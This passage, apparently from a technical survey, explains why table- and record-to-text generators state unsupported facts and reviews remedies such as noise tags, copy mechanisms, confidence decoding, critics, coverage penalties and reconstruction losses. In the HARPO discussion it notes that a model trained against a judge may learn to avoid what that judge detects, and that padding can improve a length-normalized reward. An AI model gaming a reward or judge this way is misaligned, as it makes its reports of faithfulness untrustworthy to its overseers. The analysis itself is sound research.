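WikiBio is harder to filter because each reference text is one sentence, so deleting the sentence deletes the whole example. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) trained a generator on only the cleanest 20% of the data. Precision on the overlap score PARENT barely rose, from 75.9 to 76.3, while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7 and BLEU from 41.0 to 31.9. This is not a clean test of the explanation, because the generator also had only a fifth as much data, but it shows that discarding examples has serious drawbacks.

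Adding facts to the record can also reduce the mismatch. In 2018, Qader and colleagues trained a model to find slot values in the text of the company corpus and added them to the infoboxes, which raised the number of slots from 304,475 to 328,682. They did not train a generator on the original infoboxes for comparison. The chart study includes such a comparison for one missing fact, the chart's title. Adding titles to the input lowered an automatic score for contradictions from 67.8 to 23.5. Without the title, the input does not specify what the numbers measure, so the generator has to fill that in. Adding facts only works if they are also available when the generator is in use.

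### Labelling the noise

Fillippova's main proposal keeps all the training examples but tells the generator how noisy each one is. The simpler of two noise scores is the share of the reference text's words that do not appear in the record:

$$\text{hal}_{WO} = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

Here $W_y$ is the set of words in the reference text and $W_x$ is the set in the record. Kian Emadi's sentence has 14 different tokens, including punctuation, and only "kian", "emadi" and "track" are in his infobox, so its score is $1 - 3/14 = 0.79$. This exaggerates the noise, because the score counts "is" and "a" as unsupported, and also "cyclist", even though the infobox lists a cycling team.

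The other score compares two language models with the same architecture. One, $LM$, sees only the reference texts. The other, $LM_x$, sees the record as well. A word counts as noise if $LM_x$ predicted a different word and $LM$ gave the actual word a higher probability:

$$\text{hal}_{LM} = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_t \neq y_t \ \text{ and } \ p_{LM}(y_t) > p_{LM_x}(y_t)\right]$$

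Here $|y|$ is the length of the reference text, $y_t$ is its word at position $t$, and $\hat{y}_t$ is the word that $LM_x$ predicted there. Suppose the record lists someone's profession as writer but has no nationality, and the reference text reads "is a french writer". After "is a", $LM_x$ puts most of its probability on "writer". $LM$ is not given the record, so it assigns some probability to every nationality. It therefore gives "french" a higher probability than $LM_x$ does, which marks the word as noise.

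Fillippova sorted the training examples into five groups by score and put a tag for the group at the start of each record. When the trained generator was in use, every record got the tag for the least noise. Human raters then judged 200 outputs per system:

| Generator | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| With word-overlap tags | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
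| With language-model tags | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

All three generators had the same architecture and learned from the same noisy texts, so the improvement must come from the tags. A standard generator seems to learn both a strict and a loose way of writing from its data, and to mix them because nothing in the input indicates which to use. With word-overlap tags, the cleanest tag may work partly by making the text shorter, but the generator with language-model tags expressed as many table cells as the standard one.

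The language-model score misses unsupported facts that the model has learned to guess well. For example, a reference text about Ozren Nedoklan calls him a Yugoslav footballer and manager, although his record lists neither his nationality nor his occupation. The sentence gets a noise score of zero because $LM_x$ can infer these facts from his clubs and his years as a manager, although "Yugoslav" is only a good guess and not a safe inference like "footballer".

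### Weighting single words

Rebuffel and colleagues label each word, whereas a tag for the whole sentence treats Kian Emadi's name and birthday alike. A noun, adjective or number gets a score of 1 if it appears in the record, and otherwise a score that depends on how often it occurs alongside the record's values elsewhere in the data. The procedure averages these scores over each statement in the sentence and labels the statement's words as unsupported if the average is 0.4 or less. On 300 sentences that people had also labelled, about 81% of the words it flagged were unsupported, and it found 60% of the unsupported words.

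The generator has three decoders that run side by side, for content, hallucination and fluency. It combines their internal states $d_t^f$ at each word:

$$d_t = \sum_{f=1}^{3} \omega_t^f d_t^f$$

During training, the fluency decoder always has a weight $\omega$ of 0.5. The other 0.5 goes to the content decoder if the next word is supported and to the hallucination decoder if it is not. The model can therefore learn sentence structure from the full text while learning unsupported words mostly in the hallucination decoder. For generation, the researchers set the weights by hand to 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency.

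They compared this design with a generator trained on texts from which they had deleted the flagged words, and with the system that had the highest BLEU score:

| Text | BLEU | Unsupported words (automatic) | Words per sentence | Fully factual (human) | Table cells expressed (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | – | 23.82% | 19.2 | 32.0% | 4.47 |
| Standard generator | 41.8 | 4.20% | 13.8 | – | – |
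| Trained on filtered texts | 34.7 | 0.74% | 12.0 | 86.1% | 4.07 |
| Highest BLEU | 45.1 | 10.10% | 16.8 | 55.0% | 4.45 |
| Three decoders | 41.6 | 1.43% | 14.6 | 76.6% | 4.46 |

The automatic rates need some caution because they come from the same labelling procedure that the researchers used to filter the texts and train the three decoders. Those systems could score well just by avoiding the words the procedure flags. The human ratings are independent of it and give the same ranking, although the filtered generator's lead over the three decoders looks smaller by the share of sentences with an error (14% against 23%).

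Filtering gives the most factual texts but loses coverage and some fluency. The record for the historian Wayne Dynes contains his birth date and three occupations, but the filtered generator wrote only "wayne r. dynes is a professor." The three-decoder version included the birth date and more than one occupation.

The weights also work as a dial. When the researchers moved weight from the content decoder to the hallucination decoder in two steps of 0.1, PARENT precision fell from 80.4 to 79.0 and then 73.0, while BLEU rose from 38.9 to 41.6 and then 42.7. This is good evidence that some of the resemblance to reference texts that BLEU rewards consists of unsupported words. (With still more weight on hallucination, the sentences fell apart and both scores dropped.)

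About 4.2% of the words that standard generators produce are unsupported, compared with 23.8% in their training texts. The founder example suggests why, since greedy decoding would have ended the sentence after the year if only 40% of the texts had named a founder. Decoding makes common patterns more frequent and rare ones less so, and a generator will therefore mostly add the kinds of facts that most texts contain, such as birth dates, nationalities and places.

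Removing noise from the training signal does not remove all the errors. Rebuffel and colleagues also trained their generators on the uncleaned sentences of ToTTo, the dataset of highlighted table cells. Raters judged 56% of the three-decoder outputs fully factual, compared with 21% for the standard generator. The percentages appear to come from only about 34 sentences, but an error rate of around 44% is still high. The filtered generator reached 50%, but only 29% of its sentences were even mostly fluent.

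Training on cleaned texts can also introduce errors. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, researchers fine-tuned the language model LLaDA on 5,000 ToTTo pairs, whose reference texts annotators had corrected. With one worked example in the prompt, the average entailment score fell from 0.63 to 0.36 after fine-tuning, and the contradiction score rose from 0.01 to 0.07. In a hand check of 30 outputs, the number that were faithful fell from 14 to 8, and 12 had the wrong name or value in an otherwise suitable sentence. The drop in the hand check could be chance, but the changes in the automatic scores are statistically significant. The study kept only the highlighted cells, so a reference text that drew on the page title may still have included facts missing from its record. However, swapped names do not look much like imitations of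 such extra facts and probably have another cause.

### Rare names and the copy mechanism

A neural network represents each word as a vector, called an embedding, and adjusts that vector each time the word appears in training. If a word appears only once or twice, its vector barely changes from its random starting value. Qader and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the vector of such a word ends up close to those of many other words, so the network confuses these words.

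Many names are outside a generator's vocabulary, so without a copy mechanism it cannot write them even when the record lists them. The company corpus has 158,464 different words, but the word-based generators had a vocabulary of 50,000, which left out about 108,000. This is a plausible reason why both generators got Federal Realty's founder wrong. Neither had a copy mechanism, and the names they substituted, such as Robert C. Smith, are combinations of common names.

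A copy mechanism lets the decoder output words from the record that are not in its vocabulary. Suppose "gorlitz" is such a word, so only copying can produce it. If the decoder gives copying a weight of 0.8 and puts 0.9 of its attention on the name, the name gets a probability of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

Copying only helps if the attention is on the right word. If 0.9 of it fell on "vassalluzzo", the surname of the company's chairman, the generator would copy that name with equally high probability, and the sentence would spell it correctly but contradict the record. Copying also can't supply a founder when the record has none, so the generator can only copy something irrelevant or choose a word from its vocabulary.

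Human ratings from 2018 support the explanation in part. Nineteen people rated descriptions of 30 companies on scales from 1 to 5:

| Generator | Correct meaning | Coverage | Lack of repetition | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Word by word, with copying | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Letter by letter | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Reference texts | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

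Copying raised the rating for correct meaning to about the level of the human-written texts, but it lowered coverage. For the production company RGB Entertainment, the generator with copying wrote one correct sentence about its industry and country but left out the founding year and owners given in the record. Part of the gain may therefore come from stating fewer facts.

The rare-name explanation looks incomplete because the letter-by-letter generator can spell any name, yet raters gave it the lowest score for correct meaning. It should have improved if vocabulary were the main obstacle. In the RGB Entertainment text, it wrote an owner's rare surname, Yankelevich, three times in a row and turned the two owners into founders, although the record has no founder slot.

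The large vocabulary gap mostly affects older systems. Newer models build words from shorter pieces, so in principle they can write any name, but they still misspell some. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, found minor errors, mostly typos in names, in 22% of the texts that a fine-tuned BART model wrote for 100 WebNLG records. Misspelt names are fairly easy to notice, but a generator with a copy mechanism can still produce a whole career that the record does not contain.

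### Habits of phrasing

A generator of this last kind wrote about Frank Lino, whose infobox gives his birth date, his birthplace in Brooklyn and a photo caption, "FBI surveillance photo". The generator got the birth details right but called him "an American criminal defense attorney". His reference text describes a member of the Bonanno crime family who became an informant. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) use this case in *Sticking to the Facts* to argue that decoders rely too heavily on fluent word sequences. "Defense attorney" is a natural continuation of "criminal", whatever the infobox contains.

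In one attention-based generator, the vector that determines the next word is a sum, $v_t = a_t + h_t$. The attention part, $a_t$, carries information from the record, and $h_t$ carries information from the words written so far. If $h_t$ dominates, the decoder works much like a language model with no record. This explanation overlaps with record-text mismatch, since reference texts full of unsupported words train the decoder to work without the record. It also predicts errors after training on clean texts, because the decoder can learn fluent sequences from those too.

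The remedy of Tian and colleagues starts with a confidence score for each word:

$$C_t(y_t) = A_t + (1 - A_t)\,P_B(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad A_t = \frac{\lVert a_t \rVert}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a_t \rVert + \lVert h_t \rVert + \lVert v_t \rVert\right)}$$

$A_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the word depends on the record. $P_B$ is the word's probability under a separate language model, which the researchers designed to learn the fixed parts of a sentence rather than facts about particular people. A word gets a high score if it comes from the record or belongs to the fixed parts of the sentence.

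Suppose "born" has $A_t = 0.3$ and $P_B = 0.9$. Its confidence is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.93$, since nearly every biography contains the word. A surname copied from the infobox, with $A_t = 0.85$ and $P_B = 0.01$, has a confidence of 0.85. "Attorney", which conveys a fact but does not come from the record, has $A_t = 0.3$ and $P_B = 0.05$, so its confidence is only 0.34.

During training, the method uses this score to sample a shortened version of each reference text that tends to leave out low-confidence words, and the generator learns from that version. During generation, the method uses the score to lower the probability of low-confidence words, a step the researchers call calibration.

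Human raters judged 500 WikiBio examples and found 79.6% of the texts from a standard generator with copying faithful, compared with 86.8% with confident decoding. The raters also accepted facts that appeared only in the reference text, so these figures do not measure precision against the record. Filippova's raters, who accepted facts from the record and ordinary background knowledge, judged 68% of the confident decoder's texts faithful and another 24% mostly faithful.

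The more faithful texts were also shorter, at 17.0 words instead of 19.1, and covered slightly less of the table. The new text about Frank Lino ends after "is an American". But shorter text does not fully explain the gain in faithfulness. In a variant without copying, the decoder could write a blank in place of a low-confidence word, continue the sentence and delete the blank afterwards. Faithfulness rose from 75.6% to 84.8% with no loss of coverage, but the share of fully fluent sentences fell from 95.2% to 89.6%.

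The method's success does not clearly show whether unsupported facts come from habits of phrasing or from mismatched texts, because leaving words out during training also filters the texts. The researchers' tests of individual components help a little. Calibration alone, with ordinary training, raised PARENT precision from 77.6 to 78.3, and the full method raised it to 79.5. Changing only the choice of words therefore helped, but learning from shortened texts seems to have mattered more.

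Lango and Dušek offer a cleaner test because they leave the trained generator alone. They add a *critic*, a separate classifier that reads the record and the text so far, including a proposed next word, and estimates the probability that they match. The combined score of a word is

$$\lambda \ln P(\text{match} \mid y_1, \ldots, y_i, x) + \ln P(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

with $\lambda = 0.25$ on WebNLG. Suppose the generator gives a wrong city a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.4, while the critic gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Undoing the logarithms, the scores are $0.5 \times 0.1^{0.25} = 0.28$ and $0.4 \times 0.9^{0.25} = 0.39$, so the right city wins.

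Training the critic requires examples of text in which an error has just appeared. The simplest version takes the beginning of a reference text and replaces its last word with one from another text. With this critic, the share of outputs containing a major unsupported statement fell from 40% to 30% in a hand-checked sample of 100. Omissions also fell, from 25% to 20%, so the improvement did not come from leaving facts out. For records with five or more triples, the share with major unsupported statements fell by 20 percentage points. The drop from 40% to 30% could be chance in a sample of this size, but an automatic entailment score also improved over the full test set, and that improvement was statistically significant for two of the other critics.

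The critic considers only the five words that the generator ranks highest, so when it prevents an error, an acceptable word must already have been among those five but ranked too low. This suggests that the decoder has the relevant information but sometimes produces the more familiar phrase. Re-ranking the next word is often not enough, since 30% of outputs still had major errors, perhaps because none of the five words led to a supported statement. The share of outputs with typos in names fell only from 22% to 21%.

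Two critics learned from examples of bad text that came from the fine-tuned generator. They barely reduced the errors, to 37%, possibly because many of the generator's likely next words were acceptable alternatives to the reference text, so the critics learned to reject correct wording.

### Knowledge from earlier training

Large language models learn facts in pretraining, and when a record conflicts with those facts, a model might replace the record's value with the one it learned. Kochelka and colleagues tested this with the altered triples that produced the White Mountain error.

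The researchers chose facts about Czech and Slovak subjects because models have learned some of these but not all. Native speakers had written questions about local Wikipedia articles, and a language model turned these questions and their answers into 1,023 factual records of one to nine triples. For 912 of them, the researchers made both an altered, or counterfactual, version and a fictional version with invented names, places or dates. Nine models described every record in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. Each model also classified every record as factual, counterfactual or fictional, which showed whether it could identify the false ones.

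The fictional records serve as a control because a model has no memories of an invented person that could conflict with the record. If such conflict were the only problem, the models should do worse only on the counterfactual records. But the main judge model, Kimi K3, scored the fictional records 0.03 points below the factual ones, and the counterfactual records 0.05 points below. More than half of the small counterfactual penalty may therefore come from unfamiliar or odd combinations of facts, leaving only about 0.02 points for conflict.

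Even that remainder may not be real. On the outputs that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than the human annotators' by 0.35 points for factual records but by only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The difference between these two gaps is about four times the whole penalty. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the penalty was 0.177, which on its own would have looked like much better evidence of conflict.

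The models' own classifications do not support the explanation much better. The two largest models scored 4.94 on records they labelled factual and 4.92 on those they labelled counterfactual. The medium-sized models scored higher on records they labelled counterfactual (4.80 against 4.72). Only the small models did clearly worse on these records (3.44 against 3.88), but they classified 33% to 36% of records correctly, which is close to guessing, so their labels are weak evidence of which facts they had learned. Some conflicts do occur, but they are too rare to explain many of the errors. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, rejected 1848 as an album's release date because it was before the singer's birth.

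Another approach is to test models on records newer than their training data. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) did this with Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025. Crowd workers marked errors in statements that four models wrote about these tables and about tables from an older benchmark, which all four could have seen in training. The new tables did not lead to more errors, and they led to fewer when the mix of topics was the same.

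The comparison is not quite fair, because the models made simpler statements about the new tables, such as which qualifying group France was in. They attempted more calculations on the old tables, where many of their errors concerned exact values. Some of the errors on new tables came from misreading the data, which can happen without any remembered fact. For example, one model claimed that a film had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only that film's awards.

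Neither study settles whether memory causes additions. Kochelka and colleagues looked for cases where a remembered fact displaces one in the record. A model can also add a remembered fact that conflicts with nothing in the record, such as a company's true stock exchange listing. This should happen more often with real subjects than with invented ones. For the two largest models, however, Kimi found unsupported information equally often whether the model had classified the record as factual or fictional. This is only weak evidence against memory as a source of additions, because judge models miss many plausible additions.

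## How repetition and needless length add to the problem

The longer a generated text is, the more chances there are for unsupported facts to appear in it. Some of the extra length is harmless repetition, but some is almost entirely errors.

### Repetition, conflicting values and padding

A generator can repeat facts that the record supports, which is clumsy but doesn't make them wrong. In the 2018 company study, for example, the letter-by-letter generator called RGB Entertainment an Argentine company "based in argentina" and gave its founding year twice in one sentence.

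Returning to the same subject with a different value is worse, as in the text that gives Federal Realty three headquarters. A company has one founding year, so if a text gives three different years, at least two are wrong. A reader can spot such errors without seeing the record.

Padding is new content that a generator writes after it has covered everything in its source. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) trained models to rewrite web pages, including one that lists five facts about Gallipoli. A model trained only to raise a quality score added the campaign's objectives, the difficult terrain and a start date of 19 May 1915, none of which the page supports. Some of this padding is true, but the date is wrong, since the landings began on 25 April.

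### How a decoder gets stuck

Qader and colleagues illustrate the most extreme repetition with the output "to go to go to go". If the decoder's state, previous word and attention are nearly the same as they were two words earlier, the probabilities for the next word will be nearly the same too. Suppose the decoder gives "to" a probability of 0.5 after "go" and gives a full stop 0.3. Greedy decoding chooses "to" every time, so the loop continues until the text reaches its maximum length.

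Teacher forcing probably contributes to repetition, because human-written text rarely contains loops and so gives the network little practice at leaving one. Beam search does not reliably prevent it. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used a copy mechanism and a beam size of four to summarize news articles, and repetition was still very common.

Repeating a phrase can also create a false statement. One source article says that Nigeria's new president will fight corruption and curb violence in the northeast. Its summary uses "in the northeast part of nigeria" twice, once for the violence and once for the corruption, but the article does not limit the fight against corruption to that region.

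### The coverage penalty

See and colleagues adapted a remedy from machine translation. The generator keeps a running total of the attention that each position in its input has received, and training penalizes it for returning to the same positions. In the notation used earlier for attention, the total for position $j$ before word $i$ is

$$\text{cov}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{i-1} \alpha_{kj}$$

and the penalty, which training adds to the next-word loss, is

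$$\lambda \sum_j \min(\alpha_{ij}, \text{cov}_{ij})$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention on position $j$ at word $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attention network also receives the running totals as an input, which lets it learn to attend to other positions. The name "coverage" is slightly confusing because here it refers to attention, not to the share of the record's facts that the text states.

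Suppose a record has three positions, and the attention weights on them are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the first word and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the second. The totals are then (0.9, 0.9, 0.2). If attention returns to the first position for the third word, with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ is $0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1$. If it moves to the third position instead, with weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the penalty is $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4$.

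The version for translation also penalizes positions that get too little attention, because a translator should translate every source word about once. A summary leaves out most of its source, so See and colleagues penalized only the overlap. Adding this penalty for the last 3,000 training steps, about 1% of the total, reduced the number of repeated phrases to about the level in human-written summaries. Giving the model the running totals without the penalty had no visible effect. Doubling $\lambda$ to 2 reduced the overlap further but made next-word prediction worse.

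The penalty has two weaknesses as a remedy for unsupported statements. It acts on attention, so it may not increase for three invented headquarters when the record has no headquarters slot to attend to. It also stops distinguishing between positions once the generator has used the whole record. If every running total is at least as large as the current attention, the sum is always 1, wherever the attention falls, and the penalty never directly rewards ending the text.

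### Human ratings of company descriptions

In 2018, Qader and colleagues also tested the penalty on records and had two more generators write from the body of the Wikipedia article. They chose companies whose pages had few views, so that raters would not already know them. The raters worked in the same laboratory as the researchers but not on the project. Each scored ten descriptions from 1 to 5, without knowing that some were human-written.

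| Generator | Lack of repetition | Correct meaning | Coverage | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infobox, word by word | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Infobox, letter by letter | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Infobox, with copying | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Infobox, with copying and coverage penalty | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Article, with copying | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Article, with copying and coverage penalty | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
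| Reference texts | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The penalty raised the score for lack of repetition from 3.3 to 3.8 with articles as input, as intended, but the score fell from 4.5 to 3.9 with infoboxes.

A likely explanation is that the copying generator's output was so short that it left little room for repetition. The paper does not give output lengths, but it does report NIST, a metric related to BLEU that lowers the scores of very short output much more than BLEU does. The word-by-word generator scored 1.93 on NIST, the copying generator 0.09, and the copying generator with the penalty 0.23. These scores suggest that copying made the text much shorter and that adding the penalty made it somewhat longer.

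The other ratings fit this explanation. With both kinds of input, the penalty raised coverage by 0.4 or 0.5 and lowered the score for correct meaning by about as much. The generated texts seem to have included more content and more errors.

However, the evidence is fairly thin. Nineteen raters with ten descriptions each make 190 sets of scores, or about 27 for each row of the table, so a difference of half a point could be partly chance. Some raters misunderstood the coverage question. The raters also saw an extract from the article, so they could accept a fact missing from the infobox. The score for correct meaning therefore does not measure precision against the record. The paper's text also calls the letter-by-letter generator the most repetitive, but its table gives the word-by-word generator the lowest score.

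### The arithmetic of length

Suppose a generator has stated everything in the record and then writes $n$ more statements. A few may be supported because they repeat the record or follow from it. If each has the same chance $q$ of being unsupported, the expected number of unsupported statements is $nq$. If these errors are also independent, the chance that none occur is $(1-q)^n$.

| Further statements | Expected errors, $q = 10\%$ | Chance of no errors, $q = 10\%$ | Expected errors, $q = 30\%$ | Chance of no errors, $q = 30\%$ |
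|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 73% | 0.9 | 34% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 53% | 1.8 | 12% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 28% | 3.6 | 1% |

The chance that a text has no errors depends on whether errors occur independently of one another, but the expected number of errors does not. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, provide data that can test whether errors are independent. They studied systems that answer legal questions from retrieved passages, and split each answer into separate claims. These are the results for three of the systems on 149 questions about the GDPR, the European data protection law. BM25 and E5 are two methods of finding passages.

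| System | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Answers with an unsupported claim | Total unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with E5 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 33 |
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 63 |
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 51 |

For the two GPT-4 systems, the formula predicts errors in 19% and 33% of answers, close to the actual 20% and 31%. The error rate per claim was almost the same for both, so the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they had more claims.

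Errors are far from independent for a weaker model. On questions about a French-language civil code, Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 made 154 unsupported claims in 168 answers. If these had fallen at random, about 67 answers would have had no unsupported claims, but 91 had none. The errors were concentrated in certain answers, including four with five each. This is probably because some questions were harder than others or because the system retrieved the wrong passages for them. Records probably vary in the same way, so the formula will often underestimate both the share of error-free texts and the number of errors in the worst ones.

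Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found little sign that one error leads to another in biographies that GPT-4o wrote from memory. The correlation between errors was only about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. When the researchers put a wrong birth date in the first sentence, the accuracy of the remaining sentences barely changed (91.2%, against 90.8% with the correct date).

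The assumption that $q$ stays the same is less realistic. In the same study, 94.5% of the facts were correct in biographies of about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500 words. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, the error rate is 5.5% for the first hundred words and about 10% for the second hundred. This calculation is rough because the model wrote a new biography at each length instead of extending the shorter one.

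Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of reliable facts. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life, its accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than when it split the same number of words between two parts. Lengthening the earlier text on a different topic made almost no difference.

These biographies had no source, but the same explanation should apply even more strongly to records, because a record supports only a limited set of facts. A generator can describe five triples with a low error rate. After that, any new fact that does not follow from the triples is an addition, so $q$ rises to nearly 1.

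### When the error rate falls but the errors increase

The GDPR results also show that an error rate can mislead when answers differ in length. GPT-5 with BM25 had half the error rate of GPT-4 with E5 per claim, but its answers were much longer, so it made 51 unsupported claims compared with 33. Which system is better depends on whether the reader wanted the extra claims.

The same problem can arise in training. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained language models by scoring sampled outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. A separate judge model marks the unsupported parts of each output, and the reward for faithfulness is

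$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge marks nothing} \\ -\dfrac{|\hat{S}|}{|y|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $|\hat{S}|$ is the length of the marked text and $|y|$ is the length of the whole output. An output of 400 characters with 40 marked scores −0.10. If it grows to 1,600 characters with 96 marked, the score improves to −0.06, although the amount of unsupported text has more than doubled. Once an output contains an error, any addition with a lower density of errors raises its reward.

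The reward of 1 for an error-free output works in the opposite direction. Suppose a text has $n$ statements of equal length, each with an independent chance $q$ of being unsupported. The average reward is then

$$(1-q)^n - q$$

With $q = 10\%$, this is 0.63 for three statements, 0.43 for six and 0.18 for twelve. The length-normalized penalty subtracts $q$ in each case, so the preference for short text comes entirely from the bonus for having no errors.

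The training runs match this prediction. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with this reward alone, its summaries quickly became shorter, and the share the judge flagged fell from 7.3% to 0.7%. With a reward for writing quality alone, the summaries kept getting longer and the share rose to 24.3%. The full method adds the writing reward only if the judge finds no errors. With it, length increased at first and then levelled off, and the judge flagged 1.1% of the summaries.

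These runs do not isolate the effect of length, because they also used different training data. The same judge supplied the rewards and the final error rates, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what that judge detects. On a question-answering test, training for writing quality alone lowered the error rate from 3.3% to 2.7%.

Counting errors per output avoids the problem with rates but has the opposite bias, because a generator can look better simply by writing less. Song and colleagues use this count as their main automatic score.

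### Where errors occur in long summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, measured how well each part of a summary follows from its source. They divided each summary into five equal parts and scored the facts in each part with an entailment model. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Most of the models they tested showed a similar decline, but Mistral 7B did not.

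The decline does not seem to be a normal feature of summaries. On news articles, the scores of human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end. The researchers suggest that the decline occurs because models attend more to their own earlier words as the text grows. Llama showed this shift and Mistral did not, but two models are weak evidence for a cause. Summarizing the source in chunks and merging the results raised Llama's score for the last part of the summary from 0.64 to 0.75 on articles of about 7,000 tokens.

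A separate sentence-level check of Llama's summaries found that 83.3% of the content was faithful when the researchers requested 200 to 250 words from 1,000-token sources. When they requested 1,600 to 2,000 words from 8,000-token sources, 86.8% was faithful. If the summaries had the requested lengths, the longer ones contained about six times as many errors despite their slightly lower error rate.

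According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), incorrect answers from language models tend to be longer than correct ones, and simple measures of length often detect them about as well as more complicated methods. Shortening an answer would not necessarily correct it, since a model may write more because it lacks the information to answer correctly.

These studies used documents or no source, and their models are older than the best ones of late 2026. The exact rates may therefore not apply to a leading model describing an infobox, but that model would still run out of supported facts.

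### What shorter text leaves out

A simple response is to limit the length. Yu and Xiong gave their rewriting model an extra reward if its output was at most 1.25 times as long as the original. Without this reward, the model wrote much longer text. With it and the other rewards for faithfulness, the Gallipoli text stayed close to the five facts but still said that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which the page does not mention. The limit leaves less room for padding, but it does not rule out short unsupported phrases like this one.

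A sensible length limit for text generated from a record would depend on the number of facts to express. A template system has such a limit built in, because it stops after the last slot. A fixed word limit would be too high for a company with two filled slots and might force omissions for one with ten.

Short text can also look more accurate than it is. Suppose two generators describe a record with eight slots, and each has a 5% chance of getting any statement wrong. If the first states only two facts, its texts will be error-free 90% of the time. If the second states all eight, its texts will be error-free 66% of the time. Their expected precision is the same, but the first generator leaves out three quarters of the record. The share of error-free texts is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of coverage.

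## How reconstruction losses are computed and which model they train

A *reconstruction loss*, unlike a length limit, compares the text with the record during training. A second model, the *reader*, predicts the record from the text, and the loss grows as the record becomes harder to recover. In several published designs, this loss trains mostly or only the reader, rather than the generator that writes the text.

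### The two cycles

Let $\theta$ be the generator's weights and $\phi$ the reader's. In the *record-text-record cycle*, the generator turns a record $x$ into a text $\hat{y}$, and the reader assigns a probability to the original record given that text:

$$L_{\text{RTR}} = -\log p_\phi(x \mid \hat{y}), \qquad \hat{y} = G_\theta(x)$$

In the *text-record-text cycle*, the reader turns a human-written text $y$ into a record $\hat{x}$, and the generator assigns a probability to the original text given that record:

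$$L_{\text{TRT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}), \qquad \hat{x} = R_\phi(y)$$

Here $G_\theta(x)$ is the text the generator writes for $x$, and $R_\phi(y)$ is the record the reader extracts from $y$. Each reconstruction loss, like the ordinary training loss, is a sum over words, or an average in some papers.

The record for Federal Realty names Samuel J. Gorlitz as the founder. If the generated text also names Gorlitz, the reader might give his name a probability of 0.9, which adds 0.1 to the record-text-record loss. If the text names Robert C. Smith instead, the reader might give Gorlitz a probability of 0.0001, which adds 9.2.

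The record-text-record cycle needs only records, and the text-record-text cycle needs only texts, so neither needs matched pairs. Much of the research on these losses aimed to use unmatched data, because pairs are expensive to collect, and better agreement with the record was a second benefit.

Training lowers a loss by following its gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. This gradient is routine to compute for the reader, but the generator's weights affect the record-text-record loss only through the words it chooses. Suppose the correct name is "Gorlitz", but greedy decoding picks "Smith" because the generator gives "Smith" a probability of 0.51 and "Gorlitz" 0.49. A tiny change to the weights might move these to 0.505 and 0.495. The output would still be "Smith", so the reader would get the same text and the loss would stay the same. The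 gradient for the generator's weights is therefore zero, even though the loss is large and "Gorlitz" was almost as probable as "Smith".

### Origins in machine translation

Both cycles come from machine translation. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, translated English sentences into French with one model and back with another. A translation got a high reward if the second model assigned the original sentence a high probability. A separate language model was used to reward natural-looking French, since a garbled sentence can still contain enough information to recover the English. They also ran the procedure starting from French. With 10% of the 12 million available sentence pairs, plus unmatched text, the French-to-English model scored 27.5 BLEU, the same as a standard model trained on all the pairs.

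Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, wanted to stop translators from skipping some words and translating others twice. They added a *reconstructor*, which predicts the source sentence from the decoder's hidden states, the vectors that the decoder computes as it goes through the translation. Training maximizes

$$\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log R(x \mid s)$$

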